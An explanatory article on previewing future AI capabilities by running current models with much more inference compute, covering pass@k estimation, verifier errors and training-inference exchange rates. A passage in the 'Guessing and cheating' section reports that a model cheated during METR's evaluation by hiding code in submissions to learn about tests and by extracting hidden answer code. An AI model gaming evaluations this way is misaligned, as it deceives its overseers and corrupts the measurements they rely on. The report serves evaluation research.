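# Using expensive inference on today's AI models to anticipate what cheaper models will do later

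## What does it mean to preview a later model by spending more on a present one?

An AI language model uses computation in two phases. Training compute is the very large amount its developer uses once, over weeks or months, to build it. Inference compute, which much of the literature calls test-time compute, is the additional amount used each time the model performs a task. Training is over by the time customers first use the model, but they can still choose how much inference compute to use. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, let it try again, or run several copies and compare the results. On many tasks, the results improve with more inference compute.

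The usual unit of inference is the token, a piece of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. Budgets vary widely. In *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model used thousands of tokens on programming and hacking tasks that take a skilled person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long ones.

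This range lets an evaluator use a current model to forecast a later one. The evaluator gives the current model far more inference compute than it gets in ordinary use, and treats the results of this "amplified model" as a guess at what some later model will do at ordinary cost. This is useful because the evaluator can run experiments on the amplified model before the later model exists.

### A small example

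Suppose a model solves a certain programming task in 2% of single attempts. Evaluators call this figure its pass@1. Someone who tried the task once would probably conclude that the model can't do it. Now let the model try 100 times, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.13, so the chance that at least one succeeds, the pass@100, is

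pass@100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Ten attempts give about an 18% chance of success, and 35 give slightly better than even odds. A later model that solved the same task in 87% of single attempts would do for the price of one attempt what the present model does for the price of a hundred. The present model's pass@100 would then have accurately predicted the later model's pass@1, though the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that such a model will arrive.

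The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model keeps failing for the same reason, the odds climb more slowly, and if it has no chance of succeeding on any attempt, more attempts don't help. On average, about two of the hundred attempts will be right, and the user needs a verifier to know which. The verifier can be a unit test, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. With a good one, the user gets a working program 87% of the time.

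A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it is allowed to use. For the task above, the curve passes through 2%, 18% and 87% at one, ten and a hundred attempts. Real curves usually average over a set of tasks, with tokens or dollars on the horizontal axis. When AISI raised the budget in steps on its suite of hacking exercises, the model solved about 8% of the tasks only with ten million tokens or more. An evaluation that stopped at one million would have recorded those tasks as failures. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its last score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute.

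Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued this point most forcefully. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, he argues that a single benchmark number obscures trends in both capability and safety, and that developers should publish curves. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a 2026 interview on the podcast No Priors, he says other researchers agree with him but still publish single numbers because everybody expects them.

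### The argument and its premises

A high score from an amplified model is a fact about the present. Turning it into a forecast takes an argument with three premises:

1. Extra inference can stand in for extra training, so that a heavily run present model performs like a better-trained one.
2. Later training, or gains in efficiency, will make the same result cheap.
3. The tasks that evaluators test resemble the tasks that matter.

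If all three hold, the amplified model's behavior on the test today roughly matches how a later model will behave in real use at ordinary cost. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so each must be judged separately.

The claim that inference can substitute for training has decent support on average. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times the inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times the training, though the gains often flatten after a few tenfold increases. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, finds that the substitution is uneven, with larger models gaining more from each extra token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gaining more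 on easy ones. A small model given extra inference could therefore get the same overall score as a large model without it while solving different problems, so a forecaster interested in one particular problem can't rely on the overall score.

Results can become cheaper in more than one way. The price of a token may fall, making the same long run on the same model cost less. Or a new model may need fewer tokens because training has built in what the old model had to work out at length. The most direct way to do that is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce, without the lengthy working, the outputs that another model (or an amplified one) produced with more computation. It is fairly safe to assume that costs will fall eventually, but much bolder to predict when.

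The premise about resemblance tends to get the least attention. Evaluators like tasks that a computer can grade, and on those tasks a model can also check its own work and recover from mistakes. AISI saw large gains from bigger budgets in software, hacking and mathematics, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model it tested levelled off within its usual budget. Steep gains from extra budget in mathematics may therefore be very weak evidence about medicine.

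### Three questions that get confused

People often confuse three questions about expensive runs: what a well-funded user can get from the model today, what a later model will do at ordinary cost, and when a given result will become cheap.

An evaluator can measure what a well-funded user can get from today's models by spending the money and counting successes, without assuming anything about future models. The measurement can still be wrong, usually because the budget was too small. No model completed one of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

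Any claim about what a later model will do at ordinary cost is a forecast, and it depends on every step of the argument. If a present model succeeds at a task with expensive inference, that gives some reason to expect a later model to succeed cheaply. Failure is much weaker evidence that the later model will also fail, because the later model may have new training data, new tools or more knowledge, none of which the present model could have produced by thinking for longer.

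Forecasting when a result will become cheap is harder than forecasting that it will, because it also requires estimating how fast costs will fall. An evaluator who correctly predicts that a result will become cheap could still be wrong about the timing by years.

In the spring of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Brown told No Priors that the run was very cheap. After the announcement, other people got GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, to produce the disproof by having it list possible approaches and then steering it toward a promising one. Brown thinks a general-purpose scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself) could have done the steering automatically, at a cost he put very roughly at between $1,000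 and $100,000.

If Brown is right, a well-funded user could have gotten this result from GPT-5.5 before OpenAI announced it, and would have had a good preview of the newer model. But nobody paid for that run. The people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a large hint, and the cost of an unaided run is only Brown's estimate. He also guesses that the cost of such a result drops by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model, sometimes more. At a factor of 10, a $100,000 result would cost $1,000 after two releases. At a factor of 100, it would cost that after one.

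### Where the idea comes from

The pairing of a slow, expensive system with a fast, cheap successor comes from game-playing programs. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move at a glance. The "expert" is a search program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before it moves. Each round of the method runs as follows:

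1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a supply of board positions.
2. The expert works out, slowly, a good move in each position.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger, and the round begins again.

In the first turn of this loop, the initial expert used 10,000 simulated games per move. A network trained to imitate it, with no search of its own, won 87 of 162 games against it, which is about even. Adding the network to the search produced a player that beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

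Anthony and colleagues also explain that the expert's strength sets an upper bound on the next apprentice's, and the quality of the imitation determines how close the apprentice comes. The expert is therefore nearly a preview of the next apprentice, though the apprentice does not always come close. They cite an earlier attempt on Atari video games in which the network stayed well short of the search it copied, even after 800,000 example moves.

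DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero ran the same kind of loop on Go in the same year. Its network started from random play and used no human games. It played itself with the help of a search, learned to predict the moves and the eventual winner, and was then used in the search for the next round (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had been working towards the same structure because he wanted to train powerful systems without first having to write down everything people care about. His method, capability amplification, calls a weak system many times to get better judgments than a single call would give, for instance by having it break a question into parts and answer each one. In the iterated version, a developer then trains the weak system to give those better answers directly, and repeats the process. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*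 (2017), Christiano points out that AlphaGo Zero does this with Go moves, and hopes that "thinking longer" might do it for questions in general without changing the system's aims. Readers who replied to the essay raised a difficulty that still matters: every game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the training an outside check, whereas a chain of answers to open questions may have none. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) counts the Hex work, AlphaGo Zero and Christiano's proposal as independent discoveries of one idea.

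None of these people were mainly trying to forecast. In their loops, the amplified system previews the next plain one by design, because the developer trains the next one on the amplified system's output. An evaluator who amplifies a present-day language model once has no guarantee that the result previews a later model. The later model may come from a different company, with different data, and may not have been trained on any of the amplified model's output.

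### Why language models made it practical

Go and poker programs could use extra computation to search. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, follow those successes with the question of whether language models have any general way to use more inference. For years the options were modest. Users could ask a model to reason step by step, or generate many answers and take the most common one. Brown recalled on No Priors that spending ten million dollars on inference with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have achieved little more than spending ten dollars.

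This changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 kept improving both with more of this training and with more time to think. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer.

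An evaluator could now increase a general-purpose model's inference compute and see how its score changed on any task that can be put into words. The range over which more compute improves scores has since grown much wider. Brown says that with a reasonable scaffold, recent models can work for weeks on some benchmarks before their scores level off. The training loop may also have returned. Ord mentions reports, which he treats as unconfirmed, that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3.

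### Why safety researchers want the notice

Safeguards take time to build, and it is hard to withdraw a capability once it is in wide use. If a dangerous ability first appears in runs that cost thousands of dollars, developers and governments may have time to study it before most people can afford it. Ord reasons that if a model needs 100 times the inference to reach some level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so at first it can do only 1% as many tasks as an equally able model that reached that level through training. He thinks the first systems to match people at some jobs might cost more than the people do. Safety researchers could then examine these systems, and policymakers could see demonstrations, before the systems change society much.

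Such a preview may give little notice. OpenAI now releases a model every two or three months, Brown told No Priors, and the only way to be fully sure what a model can do in a month of work is to run it for a month. A thorough enough evaluation could finish after the later model has been released.

High cost is also less of a barrier to someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, who may need only a few answers, than to a company that wants to automate an office and needs thousands of tasks done cheaply. Ord warns that extra inference makes more models capable enough to help such a person. That person doesn't need to wait for a cheaper model, because the expensive run is already good enough.

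## How is a model amplified, and what counts as a success?

An evaluator who amplifies a model has to decide how to use the extra inference compute and which outputs count as a success. The second decision can change the result as much as the first. For example, a model that produces one right answer among a thousand wrong ones passes under some success criteria and fails under others.

### Putting more into one attempt

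The simplest procedure is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Users pay by the token, so twice the reasoning costs roughly twice as much. Longer reasoning improves accuracy only up to a point. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models reason for up to 16,000 tokens at a time, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions) reportedly peaks.

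On longer tasks, the model works in turns. At each turn it rereads the history of the run, decides what to do next, runs a command and reads the result. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens in total. Budgets for this kind of work are therefore in the tens of millions of tokens.

The history eventually outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier turns and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. This lets a run continue for as long as the evaluator will pay, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

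A single long run is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a hacking run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the most expensive run at under $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns and paid from under $1 for easy exercises to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model.

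Irregular proposes judging whether the spending is worthwhile by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one run in five works, a success costs $50. On difficult exercises, cost per success falls at first as the budget for each run grows, because short runs hardly ever succeed. It then rises, because the extra money goes mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success may be well below the one that shows everything the model can do, so an evaluator looking for rare abilities has to keep spending after cost per success starts to rise.

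A model can also submit an answer, get a response and try again within the same run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and tested two kinds of response. In one, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, which they call oracle feedback, the software reported whether the answer was right and stopped the run at the first fully correct one. A second model checked for repetition and ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. The tokens the answering model uses between submissions count toward the same budget.

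### Spreading compute over many attempts

The evaluator can also start many runs instead of extending one. Each run begins from the same instructions, but the results differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A hundred runs cost about a hundred times as much as one, or somewhat less if the hardware processes the shared instructions only once. The evaluator then needs a way to choose among the hundred answers.

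Majority vote takes the most common answer. It needs no further calls to the model, but it works only where answers can match exactly. That suits numerical answers but generally rules out programs. Majority vote can also be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer nearly always wins with enough votes.

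A judge model can choose among answers that never match exactly. It scores every candidate, and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring one. The judge needs extra compute to read the candidates and do any reasoning, so a careful judge can use as much compute as the attempts themselves. A judge can also be wrong, and one built from the same model that wrote the answers may miss the errors that model tends to make.

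In tree search, a judge scores partial solutions before the model finishes them. The model proposes several first steps, the judge scores them, and the model continues only from the best. A search that keeps five partial solutions, tries four continuations of each and goes ten steps deep makes 200 continuations and needs 200 judgments. The Hex and Go programs use the same method, but with a game engine instead of a language model. Tree search saves compute when the judge can spot a bad start early, but otherwise it may discard the only path that would have worked.

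In a team, one copy of the model divides the task, other copies work on the parts, and one copy assembles the results. The cost is the total for everything the copies read and write, including their messages to each other. McFadyen and colleagues left out tree search and other elaborate schemes, so they regard their scores as a conservative lower bound.

Evaluators call compute serial when it is spent on one continuing attempt and parallel when it is spread over separate attempts. With enough chips, a hundred parallel attempts can finish in about the time of one, whereas spending the same compute on a single serial attempt takes about a hundred times as long. But a serial attempt can build on its earlier work. For example, the model can find a bug at turn 50 because of something it tried at turn 10 that a fresh attempt would have to rediscover.

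Whether one long run or several shorter ones work better depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed total budget over ten runs instead of spending it on one, the average share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the same split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. The test included only twelve FrontierMath problems, so the second comparison is weak evidence. Even so, an evaluator who tries only parallel attempts could miss what a recent model can do in one long run.

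### Estimating pass@k

With parallel attempts, the standard score is pass@k. The calculation in the first section started from a known success rate of 2%. An evaluator doesn't know the true rate, only that c of the n attempts were correct. The standard estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, credit it to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues.

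Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task and gets 2 right, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick 5 attempts from the 20. Of these, C(18, 5) = 8,568 contain neither of the correct attempts. So

pass@5 = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.45

The formula with the combinations is unbiased. Taking the success rate as 2 in 20, or 10%, and calculating 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41 gives an estimate that is too low on average. This is because one success too few in the sample lowers the estimate by more than one too many raises it.

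To score a model on a whole benchmark, evaluators estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates. They can't average pass@1 first and calculate pass@k from that, because models with the same average pass@1 can improve by different amounts with more attempts. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves every task half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

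The formula can't estimate pass@k for more attempts than the evaluator made, and forecasting beyond that point requires further assumptions. It gives zero when no attempt succeeds, which is weak evidence of inability when n is small. For example, a model with a true success rate of 5% fails 20 times in a row more than a third of the time. Like the earlier calculation, the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this excludes methods in which a model reflects on its earlier tries or repairs code after seeing it fail. A long run with 30 submissions therefore counts as one attempt.

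Singh and Singh add that the success rate is a property of the whole test setup. Changing the token limit, the scoring program, or the method of extracting the answer from the text changes what the evaluator is estimating. For example, pass@10 with a million tokens per attempt is a different quantity from pass@10 with ten million.

### Ten thousand tries

The best-known demonstration of repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). It tests how far a model can get with more tries alone, without feedback between them.

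They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, grade-school word problems in mathematics
- MATH, a harder set of word problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, mathematics problems in the language of the proof checker Lean
- CodeContests, competitive programming problems
- SWE-bench Lite, real bug reports and requests from software projects, which the model has to resolve by editing the code

Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four benchmarks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files. The researchers also tried smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

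Coverage rose smoothly with more attempts on all five tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model on every task when each model had one attempt, but all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. Some of the largest gains came from weak models.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
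| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts could also save money. With the same scaffold, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for a total of $10.80. One attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the DeepSeek price, 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per issue.

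Some models did not improve with more attempts. The Pythia family, eight models trained on less code than the others, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh found that the published data for the bigger Llama model also contained no correct attempt on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. An evaluator can't tell from such data whether the true chance of success is zero or one in a million, but the result is the same at any affordable budget.

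The more important limit was in picking out the right answers. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to select one answer per problem without the answer key, using a majority vote, a judge model's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. With the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%.

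Voting stalls because the extra attempts raise coverage by turning up rare correct answers, and rare answers don't win votes. A judge could in principle do better by recognizing sound reasoning, which usually comes with a right answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the smaller Llama model had reached the accepted answer to a GSM8K problem, and over 90% had valid reasoning. But the judge model they used, a small one from 2024, mostly couldn't pick out the sound reasoning.

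### What the verifier decides

If a user had a perfect checker for these problems, the model and checker together would be a working system that solves 98.44% of them. Without one, the user gets about 41%, and 98.44% is only the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. A later model might learn to give a correct answer on the first try, but that would take further training, and the coverage figure doesn't show that the training would succeed.

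Formal proof is the clearest case of a task with an exact checker. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a user can generate 10,000 attempts and keep the one that passes without reading any of them. Much of hacking is similar, since the attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked. On such tasks, an amplified model's score is close to what a well-funded user could get from the model today.

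Open questions are different because only the evaluator has an answer key. McFadyen and colleagues compared models with and without oracle feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A user with a real question of this kind wouldn't have that feedback.

Even the 9.3 points overstate what a user would get, because in both conditions the researchers gave credit if any submission in the run was correct, and a user who sees several answers has to settle on one. When they counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, because the models stayed with a correct answer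 once they had found it. In a small pilot, a judge model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, which suggests that selection may be less hopeless now than in 2024.

The SWE-bench Lite result of 56% falls in between. The unit tests are real software that anyone could run, but they come from the change a person eventually made to fix the bug, so someone with an unsolved bug wouldn't have them yet. They would have to write tests or have a model write them, and the result would depend on how good those tests were.

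### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those problems out made little difference to the results. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Rejecting a correct answer does limited harm because the model can usually try again, but accepting a wrong one is worse because it ends the search.

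Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such errors put a ceiling on what more attempts can achieve. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a chance a of writing a correct program that passes the tests, and a chance b of writing a wrong program that also passes. The user keeps the first program that passes. After at most k attempts, the chance that the user has a correct program is

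a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k]

As k grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, and the chance of a correct program approaches a / (a + b). More attempts cannot raise it above that limit. For example, the model in the first section writes a correct program in 2% of attempts. If it also writes a wrong program that passes the checker in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of a correct program, and a million give 67%. With a perfect checker, 100 attempts would give 87%.

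To measure the effect, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with rather thin tests. They used these tests to accept or reject programs, then checked whether the accepted programs worked using much more thorough tests that later researchers had written for the same tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, for models from several companies.

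Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the thin tests. For some of them, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. With these tests, no budget could raise those models to GPT-4o's level, so they could not have served as a preview of it. The usual scoring method would not have revealed this, because when the same tests are used both to choose the answer and to mark it, as in the SWE-bench Lite experiment, every wrong program that passes counts as a success.

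In a further analysis, a correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. The chance of accepting a wrong program rises with the number of attempts because the model solves the easy tasks early. On the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

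The ceiling follows from simple probability and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The advice to stop after five attempts is much less general. It comes from short, easy programming tasks and models that are now old, and Stroebl and colleagues found that some models' error rates rose slowly enough to make many more attempts worthwhile. Better tests would also raise the ceiling, since most of the wrongly accepted answers came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. An evaluator could therefore spend part of the inference budget on checking instead of more attempts, though tests written by a model can also contain errors, which this experiment didn't cover.

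### Guessing and cheating

A cruder kind of false success is possible when answers are short, because random guessing alone can produce a high pass@k. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 tries, and is almost certain to hit it in 10,000. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

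This casts some doubt on the result for Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right on 0.27% of single attempts at MATH. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it reached the right answer at least once on 57% of problems, but many of those answers could have been lucky guesses. The solutions that Brown and colleagues checked by hand came from a much larger model on easier problems, so they don't show how much of Pythia-160M's score was luck.

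Evaluators have some ways to guard against lucky guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In one analysis, they also counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. This rule excludes most isolated flukes, but it protects less well when each run allows hundreds of submissions. Evaluators can also calculate what random guessing would score with the same number of tries, or ask for a proof or a program instead of a number.

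Cheating is harder to deal with, because a model that cheats may be very capable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software.

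METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The first case is a problem for amplifying models by resubmission, because the model got the information by submitting more than once.

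The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Each rule has a defect. Counting an attempt that ended in cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with weeks of engineering when it may only have exploited a flaw in the test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

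METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, another evaluator could get a different time horizon with the same model, budget and tasks by phrasing the rules a little differently.

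## How much extra training is extra inference worth?

To use a trustworthy score from an amplified model as a forecast, an evaluator needs to know which later model would get the same score without amplification. Researchers usually describe that later model by its training compute. If 100 times the inference compute raises a score as much as ten times the training compute does, the amplified model's score is a forecast for a model trained with ten times the compute.

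Researchers count these multiples in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Let r be the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference that give the same improvement as one order of magnitude of extra training. This is the exchange rate. Multiplying inference by I is then worth multiplying training by

I^(1/r)

When r is 1, 100 times as much inference is worth 100 times as much training. When r is 1.4, it is worth about 27 times as much, and when r is 2, 10 times as much. Most published estimates of r lie between 1 and 2, so forecasters have to allow for a range of roughly 10 to 100 times.

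The estimates are easier to compare on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. A curve of equal capability connects all the combinations that give the same score. Where the curve slopes downwards, a developer can use less training compute and still reach that score by using more inference compute. The steepness of the slope is r.

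### A board game with a known answer

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues used. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played 1,024 games per pairing. Jones converted the results into Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins, and set the top of the scale using a program that plays perfectly on these board sizes.

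Each agent runs a tree search before it moves, and the size of the tree sets its test-time compute. The agents searched 64 positions per move during training, but Jones varied this from 1 to 512 at test time. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less test-time compute to reach the same rating. That makes r about 1.2, so ten times the test-time compute raised an agent's rating about as much as seven times the training compute. More training can't reduce the search below one position.

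Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this work and found that the rate changes with the level of play. Among weak agents, replacing one order of magnitude of training took slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference. Among strong agents, replacing 1.6 orders of magnitude of training took 1.1 of inference, which makes r about 0.7. Enlarging the network stopped helping about 500 Elo points short of perfect play, and further improvement required search. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared. Jones's factor of 15 is therefore a fair summary of the whole range, but it is a poor guide for the weakest and strongest agents.

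Hex is also an unusually favorable case, because the agents trained on the same game they were tested on and every game had a definite winner. The result is good evidence that training and inference can be traded smoothly against each other, but we can't use it to estimate the exchange rate for a language model writing software.

### Three kinds of language task

Villalobos and Atkinson tried to answer that from published results on several techniques, including repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that the rate, and how far the trade can go, depend on the task:

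- On most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills, one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference save about one of training.
- On tasks that involve a chain of reasoning or that split into easier parts, two to three orders of magnitude save about two.
- On tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, five to six orders of magnitude save three to four. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

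Ord's range from the first section, in which ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the training, comes from the same sources, since Forethought cites Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, for it.

Even when r is above 1, the extra compute for a single run is very small compared with training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and that a single inference takes about 3 × 10^11. Running that inference 100 times uses billions of times fewer operations than training the model again with ten times the compute. The comparison is very different for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because every user's run would need the extra compute.

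The claim about answers that are easy to check is the most striking of the three but has the least support. It rests largely on AlphaCode, a DeepMind model for competitive programming, whose scores were still rising at the largest number of samples. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their fitted curve over twice the range of the data to get a figure of six orders of magnitude, and they say they have low confidence in it. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the chance of at least one correct sample did level off. A weak verifier also limits how much training the extra inference can replace. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, chosen by a filter, the whole trade shrank to about one order of magnitude of training for 1.45 of inference.

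Villalobos and Atkinson also suggested previewing later models by running current ones with much more inference compute. They thought that on some tasks extra inference could stand in for about 100 times the training compute, which they took to be roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, not counting better algorithms. By their rule of thumb, a single technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute, and a combination can save up to two or three, or more if checking answers takes little compute. They expected little from combining more than two techniques, because techniques that work the same way can interfere with each other.

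### Converting techniques into training compute

Better scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute as the common unit and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation goes like this:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
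2. Measure its score again with the technique added.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own and could rarely determine C′ exactly. They mostly looked for published cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain.

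Many of the techniques they covered, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, add almost nothing to the cost of a run, so their gains don't measure an exchange rate between training and inference. Others use substantial extra inference, and the last column below converts the figures for four of them into r.

| Technique | Extra inference | Worth in training | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, grade-school mathematics | up to 10× | about 9× | about 1 |
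| 100 solutions scored by a trained verifier, grade-school mathematics | 200× | over 26× | under 1.6 |
| 1,000 times as many AlphaCode samples, competitive programming | 1,000× | over 100× | under 1.5 |
| An agent that searches a tree of attempts, short programming tasks | about 80× | over 10× | under 1.9 |

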